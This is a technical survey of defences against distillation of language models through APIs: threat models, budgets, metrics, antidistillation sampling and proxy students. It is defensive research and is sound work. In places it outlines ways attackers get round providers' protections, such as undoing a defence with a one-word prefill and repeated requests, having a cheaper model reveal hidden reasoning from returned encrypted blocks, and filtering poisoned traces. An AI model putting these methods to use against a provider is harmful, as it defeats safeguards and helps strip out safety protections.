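# Defending a model against distillation when the student cannot be seen

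## How distillation through an interface works and what the provider cannot see

Distillation trains one machine-learning model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the method in 2015. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gives the example of laboratories that distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers.

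Distillation becomes a problem when the person training the student does not own the teacher. Companies sell access to their strongest language models through an interface (an API) that takes in text and returns text. The caller has black-box access and sees the model's outputs but not its weights or internal states. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the terms of service of most commercial interfaces forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. But the outputs are ordinary text, so anyone who has them can train on them.

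Providers give two reasons for resisting. One is copied investment. In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, which the Taipei Times (2026) reported, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and other leading American laboratories had built. The sums are lopsided. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, put the price of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, at about 173 dollars. (That buys training data which improves a small model on some benchmarks, which is a long way from a copy of the teacher.)

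The other reason is that distillation may strip out safeguards. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the protections that stop the original from helping with, say, biological weapons. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, likewise write that distillation often fails to preserve safety. This is plausible, since a student that trains on answers about mathematics and code sees few refusals to imitate, but Anthropic presents it as an expectation and reports no measurement. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the paper, gave a related motive in a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter, 2025). He would like closed models to stay ahead of open ones for at least a while, so that people can find out what the new models can do.

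### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. The network reads all the tokens so far and computes one score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

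Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate for the next token, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is.

Suppose the text so far is "9 × 12 =" and the vocabulary has only three entries, "108", "96" and "about", with logits 5, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 2 they flatten to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and engineers call this limit greedy sampling. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The logits and probabilities are computed on the provider's side, and the caller normally sees only the drawn tokens.

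### From text to a student

To build a student, an outsider sends prompts $x_i$ to the teacher and stores each with its answer $y_i$. The outsider then fine-tunes an existing model on the pairs, which means continuing its training on new examples. At every position in an answer, the training program looks up the probability that the student $q_\theta$ gives to the token the teacher actually produced, and it adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

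$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log q_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

If the student gives "108" a probability of 0.30, that token contributes 1.20 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.50, it contributes 0.69. *SODA* (2026) specifies that the trainer masks the prompt tokens in this standard recipe, so the loss covers only the answer and the student learns to answer the questions rather than write them.

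Updating every parameter of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less. The trainer freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and the rank $r$ sets how thin $B$ and $A$ are. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than one per cent as many. After training, the trainer can add the correction to $W$ to get an ordinary model.

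One person can run the whole procedure. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a benchmark of defences, used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, both open models from Alibaba. The 10,000 prompts included 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang trained the student using LoRA at rank 16, with batches of 16 examples and three passes over the data, or about 1,900 parameter updates.

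### Returned text and returned probabilities

Hinton's original method used more than text. If the teacher's owner is also the trainer, the student can learn from the full set of probabilities at each position. It can learn that "108" is right and that "96" is a likelier mistake than "about". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual loss as a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the correct token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, both flattened by a raised temperature. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

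*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) says this kind of matching requires the teacher's full next-token distribution and a tokenizer that teacher and student share. The strongest commercial models usually offer neither. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that early interfaces widely offered token probabilities, and that many providers have since restricted them because of what outsiders could extract. When the interface returns only text, van Duijn and colleagues explain, the student gets the single token the teacher produced at each step instead of the full distribution, and distillation becomes plain fine-tuning.

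Seeing only sampled text, rather than the teacher's full distribution, limits the student less than it might seem. If the teacher samples at temperature 1, the loss on sampled tokens, averaged over many samples, equals the loss against the full distribution. The text carries the same signal with more noise, so a student needs more of it. The text also carries the teacher's phrasing and tone, which the trainer may not want. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* separates these from the teacher's decisions and finds that a small student's training effort goes into fitting both. Van Duijn and colleagues cite earlier work in which students matched a teacher's style but were less accurate on facts, a gap that usually only targeted tests reveal. A student whose output reads well may therefore have gained less of the teacher's ability than it seems to have.

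### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many current models write out a long reasoning trace as they work towards a final answer. The trace is valuable to a student because each intermediate step is a training target. It shows the student how to break the problem into parts that recur in other problems, whereas a final answer such as "999,000" on its own gives it only one number to learn.

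Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces are public. They fine-tuned one student on only R1's final answers and another on its full traces, using problems from the same pool. The undistilled baseline is the student's score before this training. MATH500 tests competition mathematics, JEEBench tests physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

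| Benchmark | Student | Undistilled baseline | Answers only | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 61.0% | 72.2% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| JEEBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3% | 21.6% | 43.7% |
| JEEBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 25.4% | 33.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

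Students trained on traces outscored those trained on answers in every comparison, but their gains over the baseline were uneven. Llama gained 17.5 points on MATH500 but scored below the baseline on code. Qwen gained only one point on MATH500, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its makers had already optimised it for that benchmark.

Jiang found something similar from the provider's side. When Jiang stripped the worked steps from the teacher's answers, the student scored 31.4% on MATH-500, against 67.8% with the steps left in, but its code score did not fall. The lower math score is only partly a protective effect, because Jiang's student is the same Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues scored at 71.2% before any training. The two papers grade answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on bare answers damaged an ability the student already had, probably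 by teaching it to skip its own working. A trainer who noticed the damage could go back to the untrained model.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Trainers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from scores on its own attempts. The student generates several answers to one problem, and a checker scores each of them. The checker may be a program that compares the final number with the known solution, a set of tests for code, or a reward model, which is a second network that grades answers. In a common variant, the update then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. None of this requires text from the teacher, so the student can keep improving after the last query. The teacher can still contribute, however. Anthropic reports that outsiders had its Claude models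 generate tasks for reinforcement learning and also grade answers against a rubric, in effect using Claude as the reward model. When the teacher grades answers, the student learns from the scores, which a defence that spoils reasoning traces does not affect.

### What is hidden and what is visible

Once an answer has left the interface, the provider "cannot inspect the attacker's downstream use", as Jiang puts it. The provider cannot see six things, each of which can change how a given set of outputs affects a student.

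- The student's architecture, meaning its size and the layout of its layers. Savani and colleagues do not expect to know it in advance, and they note that teacher and student need not have comparable parameters at all. A calculation about how one network's weights would move does not carry over directly to a network of another shape.
- The student's tokenizer. The teacher may treat "108" as one token where the student sees three, so a change to one of the teacher's token choices can land on several of the student's, or on part of one.
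- The student's starting ability. In the table above, fine-tuning on R1's answers moved Llama up by 1.9 points on MATH500 and Qwen down by 10.2.
- How the trainer cleans the data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the normal steps for any machine-generated training set: remove near-duplicates, discard incoherent text, check formats, and keep what a judge model scores highly. Trainers do this anyway, defence or no defence. Some also look for tampering, according to a US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).
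- What other data goes in. The mixture may include human writing, public datasets and the outputs of rival teachers, and the provider's own outputs may be a small part of it.
- What training comes later, including reinforcement learning.

Libon and colleagues conclude that a provider should treat filtering, post-processing and training as free to the attacker and beyond the provider's control, because all three run on the attacker's own computers.

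The provider has the teacher's weights and every logit behind every answer, and it decides what the interface accepts and returns. It can log each request with its time, account, network address and means of payment, which is how Anthropic traced the campaigns it reported in February 2026. But it cannot see the purpose of any single request. Jiang regards a distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one. In Anthropic's account, which is compatible with that view, individual prompts can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on one prompt stand out when they arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

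### The defender's problem

Suppose the provider decides to alter its outputs so that they teach less. It wants two things that pull against each other: the teacher's answers should stay useful to honest customers, and the best student that anyone can train on those answers should be weak. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, a defence that retrains the teacher's last layer, wrote this down as an optimisation problem with two levels. With $\phi$ for whatever the provider can change about the teacher, it reads

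$$\max_{\phi}\; P_T(\phi) - \lambda\, P_S(\theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D_\phi)$$

$P_T$ is the altered teacher's performance, $P_S$ is the student's, and $D_\phi$ is the set of prompts and the altered teacher's answers to them. $\lambda$ sets how much of the teacher's performance the provider will give up to weaken the student. The provider chooses at the outer level, and the student then trains in response at the inner level. This is a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game.

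*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets instead of a price. The provider may release any model whose output distribution stays within a fixed average KL divergence of the original teacher's. The student may give more weight to the returned outputs that teach it most, within a second limit of the same kind. When that second limit is zero, the student trains on all the outputs without reweighting them.

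Even with a known student, the inner level takes a lot of computation. To score one candidate $\phi$, the provider has to generate a full dataset, train a student on it and test the result, and a search needs many candidates. With a hidden student, the provider cannot evaluate the inner level with any amount of computing power, because most of the inputs are missing. The provider does not know how many parameters $\theta$ has or how the student's tokenizer splits the text in $L$. The real training set is a cleaned and diluted version of $D_\phi$. Training also stops after a few passes, well short of a true minimum, so the result depends on a starting point that the provider has never seen. Reinforcement learning may then change the student again before anyone measures $P_S$.

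No defence works against a trainer whose data from elsewhere is good enough to produce a strong model whatever the provider returns, so planning for the worst possible student doesn't help either. The provider has to specify which students it wants to hold back, and compare each with what that student could do without the teacher's outputs. For the calculation, most designers substitute a proxy student, a model they own and can train or differentiate through. Li and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that outputs that are hard for their proxies to learn from will also be hard for students they have never seen.

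## Specifying the attacker and the measure of success

A defence's effectiveness can be judged only against a specified attack. If a provider reports that its defence cut a student's accuracy from 60% to 40%, that result depends on how many questions the attacker asked, whether any were repeated, how the answers were cleaned and which student was trained. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, varied the attack while keeping the teacher, the starting student and the number of queries (1,000) fixed. They tested several defences, including antidistillation sampling (ADS), which shifts the teacher's token choices using a gradient from a proxy student. ADS limited the performance of a student trained by QEDKS, an attack that generates its own prompts from a few seeds using templates and follow-up questions. It had little effect on a student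 trained by ordinary fine-tuning on answers to a fixed set of prompts.

Most published tests rest on an unstated assumption that the attacker is weak. Libon and colleagues found that in six evaluations the attacker sends each prompt once, keeps the text as it arrives and fine-tunes on all of it. Jiang states the assumption and justifies it on the grounds that a cleverer attacker can only do better, so a defence that fails against this naive attacker will also fail against stronger ones. However, a defence that withstands the naive attacker may still fail against a stronger one. The naive test therefore gives an upper bound on a defence's effectiveness, not a lower bound as Jiang claims.

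### Query budget and data budget

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker with three items, $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the number of requests the attacker can make. The data budget $D$ is the number of distinct prompts it has. The interface profile $P$ lists the inputs, processing steps and outputs through which a caller interacts with the model.

Earlier research on copying models through an interface used one number for both budgets, on the assumption of one request per prompt. But the two budgets have different limits. At the GPT-5.4 mini price quoted earlier, another request costs less than two cents, and $Q$ is limited by money, rate limits, account monitoring and the attacker's skill at getting round them. A good new prompt takes more work, because it has to draw out reasoning worth copying and needs a known solution if the attacker wants to check the answer. An attacker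 can ask again wherever the answer was wrong if $Q$ is larger than $D$, but has to choose which prompts to send if $Q$ is smaller.

Both budgets are upper limits, and an attacker may do better by using less than they allow. When Liu and colleagues raised the query budget from 100 to 10,000 for four attacks, the student's accuracy stayed flat under one, rose slightly under another and fell under the other two. A provider that tests only at the largest $Q$ could therefore underestimate the attacker.

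### The interface profile

Every caller can send a prompt. An interface may also accept a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), earlier turns of a conversation, sampling settings such as temperature, and a prefill, which is text that the model must treat as the start of its own answer. These details can decide a result: Libon and colleagues undid most of the effect of ADS with a one-word prefill and some repeated requests. They note that DeepSeek offers prefill and that Anthropic dropped it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Sampling settings come and go too. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top_p and top_k as settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. (The last two restrict the draw to the likeliest tokens.)

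Provider-side processing is whatever the provider does to the model's output before the caller receives it. Filters remove unsafe or copyrighted passages, a length limit cuts off long answers, and another model may replace the reasoning trace with a summary. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report such summaries for the GPT, Claude and Gemini interfaces in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. A provider might summarise to save time or to hinder distillation, but Libon and colleagues consider only the effect on what the attacker receives. If a provider poisons a trace and then summarises it, the attacker trains on the summary, so a test on the raw trace provides little evidence about that student.

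The caller receives text and sometimes token probabilities or intermediate tool calls. The available outputs can differ between neighbouring versions of one model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, some users quote an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", while others still get them from GPT-5.1.

An attacker can also send some outputs back as inputs. Certain interfaces return the model's hidden reasoning as an encrypted or signed block. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack that feeds such a block to a cheaper model of the same family, which then outputs the hidden reasoning word for word. The profile should therefore record which models accept a returned block. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, for example, each block records the model that produced it, and a model can read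 only its own blocks and those of some other models.

Since interfaces change this often, Libon and colleagues advise providers to repeat the evaluation whenever the profile changes.

### Why local computation counts as free

$Q$ and $D$ limit only what passes through the interface, so the cleaning and training an attacker does on its own machines don't count against them. This applies even to reinforcement learning, since a laboratory that wants the best possible model will do it anyway. Javaheri and colleagues describe it as the most compute-intensive part of a model's later training, and they point out that earlier evaluations, including the one by Libon and colleagues, measure the student before any reinforcement learning.

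Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, write the attacker's freedom into the defender's problem:

$$\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}} \; \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(A(\tilde D);\, x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the set of altered answers, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains every such set the provider is willing to release. $A$ is the procedure that turns answers into a student, including cleaning, choice of architecture and training. $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the procedures the attacker can use. $\mathcal{L}$ is the student's loss on a new question $x$, so the provider wants it high and the attacker picks the procedure that makes it lowest. Adding a procedure to $\mathcal{F}$ can lower the result but never raise it. In a test with one student and one training recipe, $\mathcal{F}$ has a single member.

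Libon and colleagues regard $(Q, D, P)$ as a full specification, but it omits the student's starting ability and any other training data. A provider therefore also has to specify which starting models, which cleaning steps and how much later training $\mathcal{F}$ includes. Libon and colleagues suggest setting the budget limits by comparing the attack with the attacker's next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than by the size of the available benchmark. The same approach would work here.

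### The matched-utility budget

When a defence makes answers worse, honest customers ask again. An attacker using the same interface gets the same bad answers, and there is no reason to assume it will accept them when a customer would not. Libon and colleagues therefore propose a matched-utility budget, which sets $Q$ to $D$ times the average number of requests an honest user needs to get a correct answer.

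If each try is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of tries is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

Libon and colleagues used 5,231 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Suppose the defended teacher answers each of them correctly 70% of the time. Then 70% of users stop after one try, 21% after two and 6.3% after three. The average is 1/0.7 = 1.43 tries, so $Q$ is about 7,470.

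Real prompts vary in difficulty, which raises the figure. $1/p$ rises steeply as $p$ falls, so a few hard prompts add more tries than the easy ones save. The three cases below all have an average success rate of 70%.

| Chance of a correct answer on one try | Average tries per prompt | $Q$ for 5,231 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every prompt | 1.43 | 7,470 |
| 95% for half, 45% for half | 1.64 | 8,570 |
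| 85% for four fifths, 10% for one fifth | 2.94 | 15,390 |

A prompt that the defended teacher never gets right would make the average infinite, so any measurement needs a cut-off. Libon and colleagues stopped at 16 attempts, averaged over the prompts solved by then, and relied on the estimate only where at least 90% of prompts were solved. They say this understates the true budget. The shortfall would be large in the last row of the table, where about 96% of prompts would be solved within 16 attempts but the estimate would be 2.05 attempts instead of 2.94.

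The method assumes that both customer and attacker can recognise a correct answer, which is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for an essay. It also assumes that a second try can turn out differently, which greedy sampling rules out for an unchanged prompt, and that everyone gets the same degraded service. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose altering answers only for callers whom a detector has flagged as malicious. Most honest customers would then need no extra tries, so an evaluator could no longer use their behaviour to decide how many tries to allow the attacker. The defence would still harm honest customers flagged by mistake, and how often that happens depends on the detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but do not build.

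### What to record

Teacher accuracy shows what the defence costs customers. Jiang expresses the loss on a benchmark $b$ as a fraction:

$$DC_b = 1 - \frac{S_b(\text{defended teacher})}{S_b(\text{undefended teacher})}$$

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the teacher can acceptably lose. Libon and colleagues count a setting as high-utility if the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K, which allows a drop of up to 20 percentage points. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for deployment. The stricter limit is more plausible for a company that sells answers, and it would exclude part of the range over which published work compares defences.

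Student accuracy should be compared with both the student's score before distillation and its score after training on undefended answers. Jiang divides the score of the student trained on defended answers by that of the student trained on undefended ones, and calls the ratio distillation effectiveness. Suppose a student scores 30% before distillation, 57% after training on undefended answers and 48% after training on defended ones. The ratio is 0.84, which makes the protection look weak because it includes the 30% the student already scored. The attacker gained 18 points instead of 27, so the defence removed a third of the benefit. A score below the student's starting score counts as no gain, since the attacker can go back to the original model.

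Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the student sounds like the teacher. Liu and colleagues measure this as fidelity, using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are with a language model. Under an attack that trains on only the parsed answers, the student averaged 61.1% accuracy on six tests, with a fidelity of 0.073. The QEDKS student averaged 59.1%, with a fidelity of 0.349. The first student would concern a provider more if it worried about copied skills, while the QEDKS student would concern it more if it worried about an imitation of its product.

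The quality of the text needs its own measure, because a ruined explanation can still end in the right answer. Hartman and colleagues tested a defence that deletes influential sentences from finished traces. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 88.9% at every setting because the final answers never changed, but a judge model's rating of the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness fell from 4.89 to 1.06 as the deletions increased. Allouah and colleagues had a judge model score traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, with instructions to ignore length and style. On 30 traces, the judge's scores differed from a human's by 0.4 points on average, which is encouraging, though one rater and 30 traces are too few to validate the judge with much confidence.

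The computation a defence adds is best recorded separately as time per answer, memory and training. Allouah and colleagues report that ADS multiplied generation time on GSM8K by 2.93. Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that ADS also has to keep a proxy student in memory, and they found it hard to run on vLLM, a common program for serving models. A defence that retrains the teacher avoids the delay on each answer but needs a training run, and another whenever the provider wants a different setting.

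An attacker can discard or repair the altered traces it notices, so it matters how easily it can notice them. Hartman and colleagues compare altered traces with clean ones by perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model), by differences in wording and meaning, and by length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the mildest setting of ADS raised perplexity by 1.6%, and the mildest setting of sentence deletion raised it by 23.6%. But ADS changed the wording more, with a distance of 0.230 from the clean traces, compared with 0.025 for deletion. An attacker cannot compute this distance because it has no clean copy of the same answer. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that an altered trace will go unnoticed either. On GSM8K, traces altered by ADS had lower perplexity than clean ones, probably because long runs of repeated words are easy to predict, but a simple filter catches those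 runs.

### How the ranking changes

The numbers below are invented. Both defences protect the same teacher, and the student scores 30% before distillation and 57% after training on undefended answers. A passive student trains once on all the outputs, unaltered.

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher accuracy | 84% | 81% | A |
| Passive student's accuracy | 36% | 44% | A |
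| Student's accuracy after the trainer cleans the data | 53% | 48% | B |
| Text quality, 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 4.1 | B |
| Generation time | 1.2× | 2.5× | A |
| Altered answers that a simple filter catches | 40% | 5% | B |

Against the passive student, A leaves the attacker 22% of its possible gain and B leaves 52%. Once the trainer cleans the data, A leaves 85% and B leaves 67%, because many of A's changes to the text are easy to find and remove. A provider facing a capable laboratory should therefore prefer B if it has the computing time. Averaging the rows would hide the fact that the better choice depends on the attacker. Liu and colleagues also keep their measures separate rather than combining them into one score.

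Published results reverse in the same way. Allouah and colleagues found ADS stronger than a rival that takes less compute against passive students on GSM8K, but slightly weaker once the student gave more weight to the most useful traces. Results also depend on how aggressively each defence is set. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) compares a new defence, CALA, with ADS at equal teacher accuracy. With the teacher at about 79–80%, the student reached 50.8% under ADS and 47.7% under CALA, but in one of the comparisons ADS gave the lowest student accuracy of all at its most aggressive setting. A fair comparison therefore plots student accuracy against teacher accuracy over a range of settings and repeats the training, since gaps of two or three points can come from chance. In three runs on MATH, Allouah and colleagues measured a passive student at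 9.0% with a standard error of 2.9 points.

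## Choosing a proxy student and checking that its effect transfers

A provider uses its proxy student to predict how training on an output would change the real student. The predictions need to rank outputs in roughly the right order, from those that would help the real student most to those that would harm it, but they can be wrong about the size of the change.

### The training value of an output

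Start with a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy does on a task the provider wants to protect, such as school mathematics. Call this the downstream loss, and write $\theta_P$ for the proxy's parameters. If someone fine-tunes the proxy on an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, one step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters to

$$\theta_P' = \theta_P + \eta\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x; \theta_P)$$

For a small step, the downstream loss changes by

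$$\ell(\theta_P') - \ell(\theta_P) \approx \eta\, \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x; \theta_P) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add up the results. If the inner product is negative, training on $y$ lowers the loss, so the output helps. Allouah and colleagues flip the sign, so that a larger number means a more useful output, and call the result the output's value:

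$$v(x, y) = -\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x; \theta_P) \big\rangle$$

Suppose a toy proxy has only two parameters, with $\nabla \ell = (3, -1)$, and the prompt is again "9 × 12 =". If the gradient for the token "108" is $(-2, 1)$, its inner product with $\nabla \ell$ is $-6 - 1 = -7$, so the value is 7, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.07. If the gradient for "96" is $(1, -0.5)$, the value is $-3.5$, and a step of the same size raises the loss by about 0.035. A token with gradient $(1, 3)$ has a value of zero.

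The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the answer's value is the sum of its tokens' values. A provider can therefore score finished answers or score every candidate token during generation, as ADS does to shift probability towards tokens of low value.

Scoring candidate tokens directly would take a separate gradient for each entry in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetry of the inner product. It gives the rate at which $\ell$ changes as the parameters move along $\nabla \log p$, and equally the rate at which $\log p$ changes as they move along $\nabla \ell$. So the provider computes $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ once, saves two copies of the proxy with parameters $\theta_P + \varepsilon g$ and $\theta_P - \varepsilon g$, and estimates

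$$v(x, y) \approx -\frac{\log p(y \mid x; \theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p(y \mid x; \theta_P - \varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

One pass through each copy gives the values of all candidate tokens at that position.

If the shift $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference, especially in the 16-bit arithmetic that language models usually run in, and if it is too large, the straight-line approximation fails. Savani and colleagues compared the estimate with the exact derivative on Qwen2.5-3B, chose 0.01, and recommend repeating the check on the proxy in use. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, applied the measure to image classifiers and found the best shift to be 0.003 on two datasets and 0.01 on another. At those settings, the size of the estimate matched that of the exact derivative almost perfectly. But an accurate calculation on the proxy doesn't guarantee a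 good defence. At one strength, the unmodified defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by 12.2 points and the student's by only 5.9.

Other defences use the proxy differently. Allouah and colleagues also propose a value that takes less compute because it needs no gradient. It is the teacher's log-probability for an output minus the proxy's, so it is high when the teacher gives the output a high probability and the proxy gives it a low one. DOGe pushes the teacher's token probabilities away from the proxy's. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects an interface that returns logits. It trains a matrix that alters the logits so that the proxy's gradient turns away from its original direction.

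### What has to hold for the real student

The hidden assumption is that an output with a low inner product for the proxy also has a low one for the real student, whose gradients come from its own parameters and its own downstream loss. A provider can't directly compare the gradients of differently shaped networks, but the inner product is a single number for any network. People usually describe the assumption as the two models' gradients pointing in similar directions. In slides on ADS, for example, Savani and colleagues join proxy and student with an "approximately equal" sign and the label "cross-arch. similarity".

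In the toy example, the proxy's values for the three tokens were 7, −3.5 and 0. Suppose the real student's values are 4, 1 and −2. Both models gain most from "108", but a provider that steers the teacher towards "96" now slightly helps the student.

Even with perfect agreement at the start, the measure covers only one small step from the proxy's current parameters. In the experiments of Savani and colleagues, the student trained for four passes in batches of 32, or about 650 updates on GSM8K, and its gradients changed along the way. It also trained with low-rank adaptation, which restricted the directions in which its parameters could move.

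*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* describes its proxy more modestly, as a local probe for positions where imitation is fragile rather than a copy of the attacker. Its defence, CALA, moves the proxy a short distance in the direction that raises its imitation loss, then trains the teacher towards the moved proxy's predictions. CALA still depends on the proxy resembling the real student, because if the real student's imitation is fragile at other positions, CALA has changed the wrong tokens. Hartman and colleagues make this objection to ADS and DOGe, which they say implicitly assume a student architecture through the proxy.

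### Choosing the proxy

The first constraint on the choice of proxy is the tokenizer. ADS adds one proxy score to each entry in the teacher's vocabulary, so the proxy must use the same vocabulary. The real student can use a different one because it receives text, which it can tokenize differently. Savani and colleagues therefore protect DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is built on a Qwen model, with a Qwen2.5-3B proxy, and test the result on a Llama student. A company with its own tokenizer would most easily use one of its own smaller models as the proxy, but that model may resemble the teacher more than it resembles an outsider's student.

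A larger proxy takes more computation. Savani and colleagues chose one about half the size of the teacher, which roughly doubled the computation because each token takes two passes through the proxy. They suggest a much smaller one for real use. Ullah and Khojasteh used a 20-layer image network as the proxy for students of a 110-layer teacher. A very small proxy can't yet follow the reasoning in the teacher's answers, so it may learn mostly their format and phrasing. This is a risk because a capable student has little left to learn about format.

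The downstream loss determines which ability the defence protects. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of the training questions, had the teacher answer them, and used the proxy's average loss on those answers, not counting the question text. Ullah and Khojasteh instead measured how far the proxy's predictions were from the teacher's on a held-out 10%. They averaged over examples so that the gradient's length wouldn't depend on the number of examples, and got lengths between 0.77 and 1.37 on three datasets.

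The gradient's length matters because the defence multiplies the proxy's score by a strength $\lambda$, so the same $\lambda$ has a stronger effect when the gradient is longer. Hartman and colleagues ran ADS on two benchmarks with the same teacher, proxy and $\lambda = 0.08$. The teacher's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 53.8% on MATH and from 88.9% to 38.6% on GSM8K. A difference in gradient length is one possible cause, though they don't report the lengths.

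Training on broader data seems to give broader protection, at least for DOGe. Li and colleagues trained it once on the mathematics dataset GSM8K and once on Tulu, a general-purpose dataset. The Tulu version weakened students more on all four test sets, two in mathematics and two in common-sense reasoning, but the GSM8K version kept more of the teacher's own accuracy in mathematics. A provider that doesn't know what the student is for has some reason to choose the broader data and accept the lower teacher accuracy.

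A provider can hedge against an unknown student by averaging the scores of several proxies, but this is harder when a proxy's tokenizer differs from the teacher's. DOGe compares probability distributions with the KL divergence, which is computed entry by entry over the vocabulary. If the teacher has an entry for "108" and a proxy from another family reads "1", "0", "8", the proxy has no matching entry. Its probability for "108" is the product of three probabilities from successive steps, and the provider would need such a product for every entry the proxy splits, at every position. Some of the proxy's tokens will also cross the boundary between two of the teacher's. Li and colleagues mention vocabulary alignment and probability mapping as workarounds, note that these add complexity, and use only proxies that share the teacher's tokenizer.

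Their test of several proxies covered only one model family. With a Qwen3-8B teacher, they compared Qwen3-4B alone against Qwen3-4B together with Qwen3-1.7B. The drop in a Llama student's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two setups on every benchmark, and they conclude that one proxy is enough. But the result only shows that adding a second size of Qwen3 made little difference. An ensemble of Qwen, Llama and Gemma proxies might behave quite differently. For ADS, it would also take a lot of compute, since every proxy adds two passes per token.

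### Evidence that the effect carries over

Savani and colleagues report that poisoning the teacher's traces using Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the Llama-3.2-3B student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the sampling temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy didn't hurt the student. During training, the student's loss on the poisoned traces fell as usual, but its loss on held-out traces rose. The inner product predicts this pattern, even though the Llama student wasn't used to calculate it.

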